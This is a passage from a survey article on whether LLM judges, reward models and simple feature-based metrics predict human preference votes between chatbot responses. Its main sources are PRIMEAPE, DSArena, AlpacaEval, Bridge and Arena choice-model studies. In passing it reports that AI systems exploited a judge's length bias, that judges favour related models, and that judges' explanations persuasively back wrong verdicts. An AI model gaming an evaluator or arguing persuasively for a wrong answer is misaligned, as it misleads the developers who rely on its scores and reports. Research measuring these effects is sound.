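Across the five criteria, just over half of the annotators' labels were ties, including most truthfulness labels and 94.6% of safety labels. A predictor that always answers "tie" on safety is therefore almost always right. The judges match fewer safety labels because they call ties far less often than people do. In Yoruba, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models matched only 6% of the safety labels because they nearly always picked A or B.

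On macro-F1, the fixed-answer predictor scores zero for the labels it never gives, while the judges score above zero on all three. Mikhailov and colleagues also took the most common labels from the test data, which gave the predictor an advantage it would not have in practice.

Overall quality is the criterion closest to an ordinary vote, and few of its labels are ties. The best judges score about 50 on it, compared with 22.9 for the fixed answer, so they pick up much of what people prefer but still miss often. Some of these misses must be disagreements that no judge could avoid, but with one annotator per pair there is no way to tell how many.

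Combining judges didn't help. A majority vote of the five best judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and a vote of all twelve had 45.7. The top five agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.46) more than with the annotators (0.28). When one of the five was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with its usual error rate of 38%. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. In more than half of these cases, the judges preferred one response and the annotator chose a tie.

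### Explanations for verdicts that people reject

Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether a developer could catch a judge's mistakes by reading its explanations. They gave readers of English, Norwegian and Urdu the explanations without the prompt, the responses or the verdict, and asked which response each explanation favored. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers named that verdict from 87% of the explanations and the annotator's choice from 2%.

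The explanations matched the verdicts well even when the verdicts disagreed with the human votes, so checking whether an explanation supports its verdict would miss most of the errors. Asking for explanations also made little difference to the predictions. It raised macro-F1 by an average of 1.4 points when the judge answered all five questions at once, and lowered it by 1.5 points when each question had its own prompt. Most of the gain came from three small models that often gave no readable verdict when they weren't asked for explanations.

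Explanations can also change people's minds. In the MT-Bench study, researchers showed experts GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from their own. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed, or it may just have argued persuasively, since PRIMEAPE's results suggest that a judge can argue well for either side.

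### Votes on data-science reports

*DSArena* tests newer judges on much longer material. A user uploads a dataset with a question, two AI agents each write a complete analysis, averaging 13 pages, and the user picks one. There is no tie option, so guessing would match the user's vote 50% of the time. On 500 of these comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the vote 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the judges are too small to rank them.

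Users favored reports with more figures and more pages more strongly than the judges did. Users picked the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the judges picked it 56.7% of the time on average. For the report with more pages, the rates were 68.9% and 57.6%. The judges more strongly favored analyses in which the agent had used more tools, for example by running more code. They picked those 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for users.

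In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37, while each judge chose it in 25 to 29. In one comparison about survival data, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, but all three judges preferred the other report. Two of them credited that report for handling incomplete follow-up properly and for not treating a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The judges' preference for the more correct reports isn't surprising, because they also decided which reports were more correct. The more informative result is that users chose the report with better figures more often than not.

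The judges also ranked the 12 models differently from the users. The rank correlation with the users' ranking was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model appeared only about 83 times in the 500 comparisons, so chance accounts for some of the mismatch with users and some of the differences between judges. But more votes would not remove the mismatch entirely, because users preferred figures and judges preferred tool use, and these preferences favor different models.

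### Arena votes with the ties left in

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tested judges on 3,000 Arena comparisons, including ties, and on the test set of PandaLM, an open model trained to judge. They searched 4,480 combinations of open model, prompt and settings for their own judges, and chose the best small, medium and large ones.

| Predictor | 3,000 Arena votes | PandaLM test set |
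|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33% | 33% |
| Always the longer response | 42% | 60% |
| PandaLM-7B (trained judge) | 38% | 62% |
| JudgeLM-7B (trained judge) | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini with a standard judging prompt | 50% | not tested |
| Best small open judge found | 45% | 67% |
| Best medium open judge found | 47% | 78% |
| Best large open judge found | 49% | 76% |

The best result on Arena votes, 50%, is only eight percentage points above the result of always picking the longer response. It looks better after allowing for ties. If 30% of the votes were ties and the judge never answered "tie", matching 50% of all votes would mean matching 71% of the votes for A or B.

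Larger models matched human votes more often. With the same prompt, agreement on Arena votes rose from 36% for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 50% for one with 72 billion. How the judge expressed its preference mattered almost as much as the choice of model, and having it score both responses together worked best. Agreement also rose when results were averaged over both response orders, but fell when the judge was asked for an explanation. AIMS's *JudgeTuning LMSys human agreement*, an entry in a Stanford database, lists seven judges' results for each of the 3,000 comparisons, so anyone can look up which votes they missed.

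These judges are from 2024 or earlier, but newer models don't always predict human votes better. In Han and Kim's 2026 test, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with Arena voters less than the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several 2026 models on the narrower question of where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's response. They put the same ad before, early in, late in or after a response, and had people compare the versions on six criteria, with ties allowed. They collected 18,576 judgments, half with the ad marked as sponsored and half with it unmarked. Eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made the same comparisons. The best accuracy was 48.1% in one condition and 50.3% in the other. Even the most consistent judges changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two versions swapped places.

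People's average preferences among the four positions were stable, though individual votes could still be hard to predict. Ai and colleagues split the conversations into halves and estimated from each half how much people liked the four positions. The two estimates had a reliability of at least 0.966.

### The 2025 shared task

*Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, in which research teams compete on the same data. The task used the 1,242 English comparisons that later became part of PRIMEAPE. It split ties into "both good" and "both bad", which made four labels, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

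| Entry | Safety | Truthfulness | Overall quality | Average of five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbaNexAI | 94.2% | 75.2% | 39.4% | 57.0% |
| FHS (submitted late, unranked) | 83.3% | 80.5% | 10.1% | 53.9% |
| UTK | 49.0% | 38.6% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Organizers' baseline | 18.0% | 18.0% | 49.6% | 29.7% |

The winner, VerbaNexAI, used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and added summaries of similar, already judged comparisons to its prompt. It won by a wide margin on average, but on overall quality it was ten points behind the organizers' baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a plain prompt.

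A system can raise its average score by learning which label people usually give. Annotators call safety a tie about 95% of the time across PRIMEAPE, so a system that always answered "both good" could score about as well as VerbaNexAI on that criterion. VerbaNexAI may have learned to do something close to this from the judged examples in its prompt. The baseline had no examples and did badly on safety, but it was the best entry at predicting which response people liked more overall.

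### What training on votes adds

*LLMAdBench* trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on some of its human votes and tested it on conversations left out of training. Its accuracy was 50.5% and 55.8% in the two conditions, about two and five points above the best of eight prompted judges. All eight are general-purpose models, and most are far larger than Qwen3-8B. The votes therefore contained predictable patterns that the prompted judges missed when given instructions alone.

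The advantage of training a judge may not carry over to other sets of votes. PandaLM-7B and JudgeLM-7B did no better on Arena votes than always choosing the longer response. Salinas and colleagues attribute this to Arena's prompts, which are longer and more complex than those in the two models' training data. Even on PandaLM's own test set, the 70-billion-parameter PandaLM matched 67% of the votes, while an open model not trained for judging, with fewer than half as many parameters, matched 78%. In the shared task, UTK's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the organizers' data, did better than the baseline on average but far worse on overall quality.

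In 2024, the team behind Chatbot Arena ran a public competition on Kaggle, a data-science contest site. Entrants had to predict the probabilities of a vote for A, a vote for B and a tie. Yang and colleagues used the 57,477 training votes and reported accuracies of 84.8% for a trained Gemma-2-27B, 86.9% for a trained Llama-3-70B and 78.3% for GPT-4 without such training.

These figures are hard to believe. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 matched only 64% of Arena votes with ties included. Disagreement between people also sets a limit. With three labels, if two raters agree at a rate a, then

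best possible agreement with one vote ≤ (1 + √(6a − 2)) / 3

The MT-Bench experts agreed with each other 63% to 67% of the time with ties included. If Arena voters did the same, even a perfect predictor that knew nothing about the voter couldn't match more than about 81% of their votes. GPT-4's log loss of 1.07 also looks odd for a judge that was right 78% of the time, because it was barely better than the loss from giving every outcome equal probability. Yang and colleagues' results therefore can't show how much training adds.

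The results from *LLMAdBench* support training a judge when a developer has many votes from the same kind of people on the same kind of task. For new tasks, a strong prompted model is the safer choice.

### Biases measured against people

For predicting votes, a bias is a difference between judges and people on the same comparisons. A judge that picks the longer response 65% of the time is not biased toward length if people also pick it 65% of the time.

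In PRIMEAPE, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%. People therefore share most of the judges' apparent preference for length. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer response as often as people did when the two responses had similar lengths, but nine percentage points more often when one was at least twice as long as the other. In Hindi, where the annotators favored long responses especially often, the judges favored them slightly less.

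Many tests of length bias don't include a measure of how often people prefer the longer response. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the longer of two news summaries won 74% of the comparisons in which a judge kept its verdict after the order was swapped. The share fell to 57% when they held all summaries to the same target length. Length was strongly linked to the verdicts, but readers might also have preferred the longer summaries, which could include more of the article.

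PRIMEAPE's judges picked whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. Small models account for most of this. Qwen2.5-7B picked whichever came first in 45.7% of comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in only 2.2%, and GPT-5 slightly favored the second position. Human annotators also chose response A more often than response B, in 58% to 64% of untied judgments on every criterion except safety. They saw each pair in only one order, so it is unclear whether they favored the position or the responses in it were better.

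The position a judge favors can depend on the prompt's layout. Zarei and colleagues tried placing a news article before or after two summaries of it. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. When judges had to pick a winner, they changed their verdicts when the order changed in 24% to 53% of pairs. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 44% to 65% when judges could answer "equal" and had to reflect on each criterion before deciding. The study has no human votes, so it doesn't show whether the more consistent verdicts were closer to what readers would choose.

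**Own model family.** The 2023 study found that GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate 10 points higher than people did, and the first version of Claude gave its own a win rate 25 points higher. The researchers considered the data too limited to call this a bias. PRIMEAPE has better evidence because it compares each judge with the annotators and with unrelated judges on the same responses. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favored the related model by 5 to 11 points. The excess was largest when GPT-5 judged responses from GPT-4.

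Judges don't reliably favor responses from their own company's models. GPT-4o mini favored its own responses by 10 points but marked down GPT-4's by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own. This bias matters most for leaderboards, because it raises the same models every time. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge unrelated to the models being compared, or can use a sample of human votes to measure how much more the judge favors a model than people do.

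**Language.** PRIMEAPE's judges agreed with people most in Hindi, with a median macro-F1 of 56.2, compared with 35.4 to 44.5 in the other six languages. Each language had different annotators, and those for Hindi called a tie on overall quality 2.0% of the time, compared with 33.5% for Urdu. Judges rarely call ties, so they agree more easily with annotators who rarely do. The higher Hindi score therefore doesn't mean that the judges understand Hindi best.

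Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, avoided differences between annotators by using translated exam questions with known answers. Their seven judges, including GPT-5.1, picked the correct answer most often in European languages and least often in Swahili and Yoruba. When one answer was in English and the other wasn't, most judges tended to favour the English one. The gaps between languages were smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business. These results measure correctness, and no one has yet shown how large the effect is for human votes. A judge that is poor at identifying correct answers in Yoruba will probably also be poor at predicting what Yoruba speakers prefer.

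### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

If a judge differs consistently from people, a developer can estimate the difference and subtract it. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Bridge, which adjusts the judge's probabilities afterwards without changing the judge.

With two labels, Bridge first turns the judge's probability p for response B into a score, z = log(p / (1 − p)). A score of zero means 50%, and higher scores favor B. Bridge then assumes that

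judge's score = β × people's score + γ × x

where x is a difference between the responses, such as how much longer B is. If β is above 1, the judge is more extreme than people. If γ is negative for length, the judge gives longer responses less credit than people do. Solving for the people's score gives

people's score = (judge's score − γ × x) / β

Suppose β is 2, γ is −0.5 and B is one standard deviation longer than A, so x is 1. If the judge gives B a probability of 90%, its score is 2.20. The corrected score is (2.20 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.35, or 79%, so the prediction is still B but with less confidence. If the judge gives B 43%, the correction raises it to 53% and the verdict changes from A to B. Bridge sets β and γ to the values that make a small set of human votes most probable. Ties need two cutoffs on the score, and scores between them are most naturally read as ties.

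Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 Arena comparisons and a set of human ratings of single responses. They fit Bridge's corrections to between 20 and 320 human labels and tested them on other items. On average across the judges, Bridge improved accuracy, calibration and log loss on both datasets.

The Bridge paper plots the gains as curves and gives no single figure for them. The largest improvements came from rescaling the judge's probabilities alone, without features such as length. A standard logistic regression on those probabilities also beat the raw judge, and Bridge was clearly better than the regression only on ratings of single responses. For Arena, a few dozen to a few hundred human votes are enough to correct much of a judge's overconfidence, and a developer could do this with ordinary statistical software.

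Bridge also measures which response features judges and people weigh differently. On Arena comparisons, all six judges favored long responses and creative or engaging ones less than voters did, and favored bold text more. On technical questions alone, the differences weren't statistically significant, although the sample was smaller.

The finding on length seems to contradict PRIMEAPE, where judges favored long responses more than people did. This may be partly because Bridge estimates the effect of length with bold text and other features held constant, while PRIMEAPE counts how often the longer response wins. Long responses often contain more bold text, so a judge that favors bold text will pick many of them. The people also differ, since Arena's voters are members of the public asking their own questions and PRIMEAPE's are trained annotators. Users in *DSArena* also favored longer reports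 more than the judges did, at least when length is measured in pages. Automatically penalizing length in a judge's verdicts could therefore reduce the judge's agreement with some groups of voters.

### Why the headline figures differ so much

Published agreement rates differ partly because some studies include ties as a third label and others use only two labels. GPT-4 matched 66% of expert votes on MT-Bench with ties included, and the judges in *DSArena* matched about 67% of votes with no ties allowed. The *DSArena* result is much weaker, because random guessing would match 50% of votes with two labels and 33% with three.

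How often a judge matches human votes can depend as much on the data as on the judge. Salinas and colleagues' medium judge matched 47% of the Arena votes and 78% of the votes in PandaLM's test set, with the same three labels in both. Picking the longer response matched 42% of the Arena votes and 60% of PandaLM's, so PandaLM's votes were easier to predict even for a method that ignores the content.

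People also disagree less about some questions than others. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), judges marked each written criterion for a software specification as "satisfied" or "not satisfied". A single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of the criteria, and two reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%. Whether a specification mentions a particular requirement leaves little room for taste, so agreement near 90% is realistic for such questions. That agreement is weak evidence of how well judges can predict which of two chat responses someone will like.

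Studies also differ in whether they compare the judge with one person or a group. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared a judge of written arguments with 288 participants and reported that the judge matched their majority vote 72.0% of the time. As He and colleagues found with software ratings, pooling people's answers can make a judge look better than it would against individuals. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also reports 84.1%, which is the judge's average score in the alternative annotator test, not an agreement rate.

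Finally, studies differ in how similar the two responses are. The 2023 experts often compared GPT-4 with much weaker models, while the people in *LLMAdBench* compared two copies of one response with the same ad in different places. When responses are that similar, people often vote for a tie if they can. If they can't, as in *DSArena*, they have to pick one, and when voters are evenly split on a pair, any judge will match only about half of the votes.

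## Fixed-feature metrics compared with LLM judges

In Salinas and colleagues' test, always picking the longer response matched 42% of Arena votes with ties included, and the best LLM judge matched 50%. When such a simple rule comes that close, a judge's agreement rate is hard to interpret without the scores of simple predictors on the same votes.

### What counts as a fixed-feature metric

A fixed-feature metric describes each response with a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The designer can set the weights by hand or fit them to earlier votes.

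The simplest fixed-feature metric uses only length and picks the longer response. Larger ones add counts of lists, headings and bold phrases, a readability formula based on word and sentence length, and sometimes a score for tone.

Word-overlap metrics also need a reference answer. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, finds the share of the response's word sequences that also appear in the reference, for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

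BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty is 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − reference length / response length) otherwise. ROUGE reverses BLEU's comparison by measuring the share of the reference's word sequences that appear in the response.

Suppose the reference for the leap-year prompt is "No, 2100 is not a leap year because it is not divisible by 400." Every word sequence in the short answer, A, appears there, so all four shares are 1. A has 7 words and the reference has 14, so A's BLEU score is exp(−1), or 0.37. The long answer, B, scores close to zero because few of its four-word sequences match. But B's conclusion, that 2100 is a leap year because it is divisible by 4, contains 10 of the reference's 14 words, while A contains only 7. BLEU gives the higher score to A, which is correct, while ROUGE, counting single words, gives it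 to B, which is wrong but won the rater's vote.

### A prediction with invented weights

A weighted sum becomes a probability through the same formula as in the Bradley–Terry model. Here are invented weights for the leap-year comparison:

| Feature | A | B | Difference (B − A) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of word count | 1.95 | 5.52 | 3.58 | 0.4 | 1.43 |
| Headings | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
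| Lists | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Tables | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Reading ease, in tens of points | 9 | 6 | −3 | 0.1 | −0.30 |

The contributions add up to 1.73, so the probability of a vote for B is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.73)), or 85%.

None of these features depends on whether 2100 is a leap year. The designer could add a feature that does by having a language model score each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. If A gets a 10, B gets a 2 and each point is worth 0.2, B loses 1.6 relative to A, and its probability of being preferred falls to 53%.

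This is a borderline case. The weights are still fixed, and anyone can see that B lost slightly more for its errors than it gained for its length. But a language model reads the response and scores its accuracy, so the metric has some of a judge's costs and errors. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses this design, with GLM 5.2 scoring accuracy and Claude Opus 4.8 as a check. The two models put a response in the same band (low, middle or high) 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. They agreed on most high scores but often disagreed on middling ones.

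### Judges and simple rules on the same votes

Few studies score judges and fixed-feature metrics on the same votes. One of the earliest comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard for chat models from 2023 and 2024. Its developers collected four human votes on each of about 650 comparisons and scored every predictor, including a held-out human, against the majority of three votes.

| Predictor | Agreement with the majority | Rank correlation with people's ranking of models |
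|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| Held-out human | 65.7% | 1.00 |
| Claude | 65.3% | 0.93 |
| Always the longer response | 62.2% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 0.72 |

The length rule beat ChatGPT and came within four points of a person. Guessing would score 50%, and the length rule's gain over that was nearly two thirds of GPT-4's. But the length rule was by far the worst of the five at ranking models. Its errors always favor the wordier model, so they cancel out less than ChatGPT's do. The ranking covered only nine models, so the correlations are rough.

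*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) tested more kinds of metric on 889 Arena comparisons, but compared them with reward models instead of prompted judges. Other language models wrote the reference answers for BLEU.

| Predictor | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
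| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. The length rule scored 65.1%, far above the 42% in Salinas and colleagues' test, probably because that test counted ties. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU with five references was at most slightly worse than the reward models.

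BLEU did well largely because its reference answers came from strong models. With a reference from a very weak model, it matched fewer votes than the length rule. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro also worked less well than Claude's, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. BLEU was weakest on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can be written quite differently. Averaging BLEU and reward model scores matched more votes than using either alone, so each captured information the other missed.

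*DSArena* (2026) allows an indirect comparison between counting figures and using LLM judges. Users chose the report with more figures slightly more often than any of the three judges agreed with users' votes. If few pairs had equal numbers of figures, counting figures would have predicted the votes about as well as the judges did.

There is still no test of current judges against a fitted metric with many features on the same votes. Of the comparisons above, AlpacaEval uses old judges, Chang and colleagues tested no prompted judges, and *DSArena* wasn't designed to test a metric.

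### Cost, repeatability and content

People usually recommend fixed features because they are cheap to run, repeatable and open to inspection, and LLM judges because they can check content and follow new criteria.

**Cost and speed.** In AlpacaEval's test, GPT-4 cost $13.60 and took 24 minutes per 1,000 comparisons, while the length rule cost nothing. The price difference matters less now. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several judges answer about 5,000 questions about texts, such as how coherent an essay is. JEV, which returns only probabilities, cost six cents, and three LLM judges cost about $2 to $20. Price and speed still matter in training, where a model may need scores for millions of responses. Chang and colleagues found BLEU up to 48 times faster than the smaller reward model, not counting the time to write references.

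A length rule gives the same result every time, but an LLM judge may not. In a small check by Rao and Callison-Burch, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items. Some newer judges are very stable, though. Perplexity's Decider, which returns only probabilities, gave identical answers on every item the researchers repeated minutes later.

LLM judges are clearly better than fixed-feature metrics at checking content, but this helps predict votes less than one might expect. When GLM 5.2 gave two Arena responses different accuracy scores, the higher-scoring response won 58% of the time, or 64% when the scores fell in different bands. Fradkin and colleagues counted ties as half a win, which pulls both figures toward 50%. Even so, an accuracy check alone predicts votes about as well as length does, or slightly worse.

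Changing the criterion for an LLM judge takes only a new instruction, while changing it for a weighted sum of features takes new weights and usually new votes. Fixed weights also can't account for how people's preferences vary between prompts. People may want a long answer to one question and a single line in reply to another, and a judge can use the prompt to tell which.

A metric's weights are easy to read but harder to interpret. A positive weight on length could mean that raters like long answers or that long answers contain more of what raters want. An LLM judge can explain its verdict in words, but Mikhailov and colleagues found that the explanation can support the verdict even when people disagree with that verdict.

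Simple metrics are also easy to exploit. A feature can predict people's votes on existing responses but become misleading once developers train models to increase it. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because people also favored longer responses. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), AI systems could then exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena leaderboard from 0.93 to 0.98.

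### Thirteen features and 128,317 Arena votes

Fradkin and colleagues' November 2026 paper is the most detailed feature-based study of votes. It uses 128,317 English comparisons from Arena, collected in mid-2024 and mid-2025, with responses from 105 models. Users picked A in 34% of comparisons and B in 35%, called a tie in 17%, and rejected both responses in 15%.

The researchers measured thirteen features of each response: length, numbered lists, bulleted lists, headings, bold phrases, tables, emoji, links, reading ease, positive tone, negative tone, assertive phrasing, and tentative phrasing. A small language model classified the tone and phrasing, and a program measured the rest. GLM 5.2, which was instructed to ignore style, then added the accuracy score.

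Their choice model gives each response a value, V, made up of

V = weighted features − cost of inaccuracy + model effect + position effect

The model effect covers whatever makes one AI model's responses more popular than their accuracy and style would predict. "Both bad" is a third option with its own value, V₀, which depends on the prompt. The probability of a vote for A is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V₀))

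Invented values of 1.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for "both bad" give probabilities of 33%, 55% and 12%. A tie counts as half a vote for each response.

Unlike a fixed-feature metric, the full model lets the weights vary with the prompt and between users. Most weights follow a bell curve across users, with a center and width estimated from the data. The study doesn't track individual users, so it infers their differences from the overall pattern of votes. For example, adding a link to one response would shift votes in a consistent direction if everyone liked links equally, but would make votes harder to predict if half of users loved links and half hated them.

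#### How well it predicts held-out votes

Fradkin and colleagues tested the model on 12,921 votes they hadn't used to fit it. The last three rows below show the average log loss per vote, converted from the total log-likelihoods they report. The first two rows are calculations for comparison.

| Predictor | Log loss per vote |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for A, B and "both bad" | 1.10 |
| The overall share of each outcome | about 1.01 |
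| Which models wrote the responses | 0.98 |
| Models, style and accuracy, with the same weights for everyone | 0.93 |
| Full model, with weights that vary | 0.92 |

Knowing only which models wrote the responses helps very little. Adding style and accuracy with the same weights for everyone gives about three quarters of the remaining improvement, and varying the weights gives the rest, so fixed weights predict an anonymous user's vote almost as well. All the gains are modest, and most of the uncertainty about individual votes remains. The study compares its model only with simpler formulas, so it doesn't show whether an LLM judge would predict these votes better.

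#### What users value

Accuracy has the largest effect, but mainly when a response is badly wrong. For a user with average tastes, and leaving out "both bad" votes:

- A response that scores 10 for accuracy beats an otherwise identical one that scores 7 only 57% of the time.
- A response that scores 7 beats one that scores 3 in 73% of cases.
- A response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time.
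- A response with a table beats the same response without one 54% of the time.

These effects depend on the prompt. The longer response's win rate rises from 60% to 66% on one common type of prompt. On prompts where the winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted, inaccuracy counts against a response only 58% as much as usual.

Users' preferences also appear to vary widely. The model estimates that 42% prefer responses without tables, 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter responses. It also estimates that 16% give no weight to accuracy, but that figure depends on assuming that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fits equally well with 10% of users mildly preferring them.

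These percentages may exaggerate the lasting differences between people. Because the model treats every vote as coming from a different person, a user who wants a table on Monday and not on Tuesday looks the same as two users with opposite tastes. Errors in the accuracy scores could also make users seem to differ in how much they care about accuracy.

#### Learning a user's tastes from 40 simulated votes

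Fradkin and colleagues also used a simulation to estimate how quickly a platform could learn one user's tastes. They created 200 artificial users with tastes drawn from the fitted model and had them choose between responses from ten AI models. In each round, the simulated platform showed a user the response that user was predicted to like best next to one from another model, then updated its estimate of the user's tastes.

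The researchers then tested the platform's picks on 800 new prompts against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on average. The platform's picks won 53% of the time before any votes and 60% after 40 votes. With perfect knowledge of the user's tastes, they would have won about 65%. Ten votes closed 29% of the gap between the win rate before any votes and the win rate with perfect knowledge, and 40 votes closed 58%.

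The simulation's assumptions favor personalization. The artificial users' tastes never change, they choose exactly as the fitted model assumes, and the platform starts out knowing how tastes vary across the population. Real users' tastes may be harder to learn, so the 40-vote result may be optimistic.

A second experiment shows a risk of optimizing for a feature. Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to four plain instructions describing what each simulated user liked. The new responses were real, but the votes were predictions from the fitted model. The predicted win rate over responses without instructions was 68%, and links accounted for 42% of the gain in value. The fitted model counts a link in a response's favor whether or not the link works, and Fradkin and colleagues note that some of the added links may not work.

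### What people say they want and what they reward

A developer could personalize a metric without collecting votes if a survey could provide the right weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) tests this on the PRISM dataset, whose participants said what they wanted from AI before rating any responses. The study covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses.

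Participants had rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. Length wasn't one of them, but it had the strongest link to their ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 5.6 more points on the 100-point scale. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and refusals and disclaimers with 2.1 fewer.

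Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who said an attribute mattered to them also rewarded it more. Initially, the average effect across the seven attributes was 0.09 rating points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the measures were crude. For example, the researchers measured "factual and informative" by counting numbers and capitalized words.

The result changed when the researchers used a better measure, scoring each AI model on each attribute by how other participants had perceived its responses. People who valued an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, and the average effect rose to 0.93 points. People's stated priorities are therefore related to their ratings, but they don't show which countable features people reward.

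Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less weight to length in others, but their relative ratings of the seven general attributes didn't predict the weight they gave to length. A developer who wants to set that weight should ask users about length, not about whether they value "helpful" answers.

Personal information barely improved predictions. A model with the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of held-out response pairs correctly, and the best source of personal information added 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible method, which lets the effect of one feature depend on the others, added 1.11 points without any personal information. Participants had a median of only six conversations, so longer histories might help more.

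Much of the 65.8% may reflect which AI model wrote each response. Model identity and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all the text features raised this to 25.6%. When both responses came from the same AI model, the feature weights predicted the preferred one only 54.8% of the time. A fixed-feature metric may therefore be of little help to developers choosing between similar versions of a model.

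### Using language models to discover features

A metric can miss an important feature because its designer didn't think to include it. Several recent methods instead use language models to find features in the data.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, published such a method in October 2026. It has three main steps:

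1. A language model reads two texts at a time and describes how they differ and which is stronger on each point.
2. The model groups similar descriptions, so that "more concise" and "gets to the point faster" become one feature.
3. A statistical model gives every text a score on every feature, using all the comparisons together.

The third step allows for the language model's habits. If the first text scores Δ higher than the second on some feature, then

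P(model mentions the feature) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)))

P(model favors the first text, if it mentions the feature) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ + β)))

The first probability rises as the texts differ more in either direction. γ is the model's general tendency to mention the feature, and β is its position bias. For example, with Δ = 1, γ = −1 and β = 0.2, the model mentions the feature 53% of the time and, when it does, favors the first text 77% of the time. When the model doesn't mention a feature, that is also evidence that the texts are similar on that point.

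Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters with known differences, such as years of experience and education. The method recovered all the relevant differences, while a language model given all or part of the collection at once missed some and merged others. On real online debates, the features the method discovered were about as good as established methods at predicting which arguments persuaded people. The researchers haven't tested the method on votes between model responses.

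*Feedback Forensics* (2025) has Gemini 2.5 Flash label personality traits in responses from Arena, PRISM and a third dataset, then measures which traits voters favor. This can reveal preferences that counts of headings and words would miss, but researchers supply the list of traits. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead looks for features inside a reward model by separating its internal activity into many simpler signals. GPT-4o names each signal after reading texts that activate it. Structured, technical content and discussion of ethics activated some of the signals that were associated with human preferences.

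A fixed-feature metric can include discovered features. It must be tested on votes that were not used to find them, because a search through thousands of candidate features will turn up some that match the votes by chance.

### Predictors that never read the responses

A predictor can do well without reading either response. The simplest such predictor always gives the most common label. On PRIMEAPE's safety question, where nearly all the human labels are ties, Mikhailov and colleagues report that always answering "tie" scores 39.4 on macro-F1, even though that metric is meant to penalize this strategy. Only four of their twelve judges scored higher.

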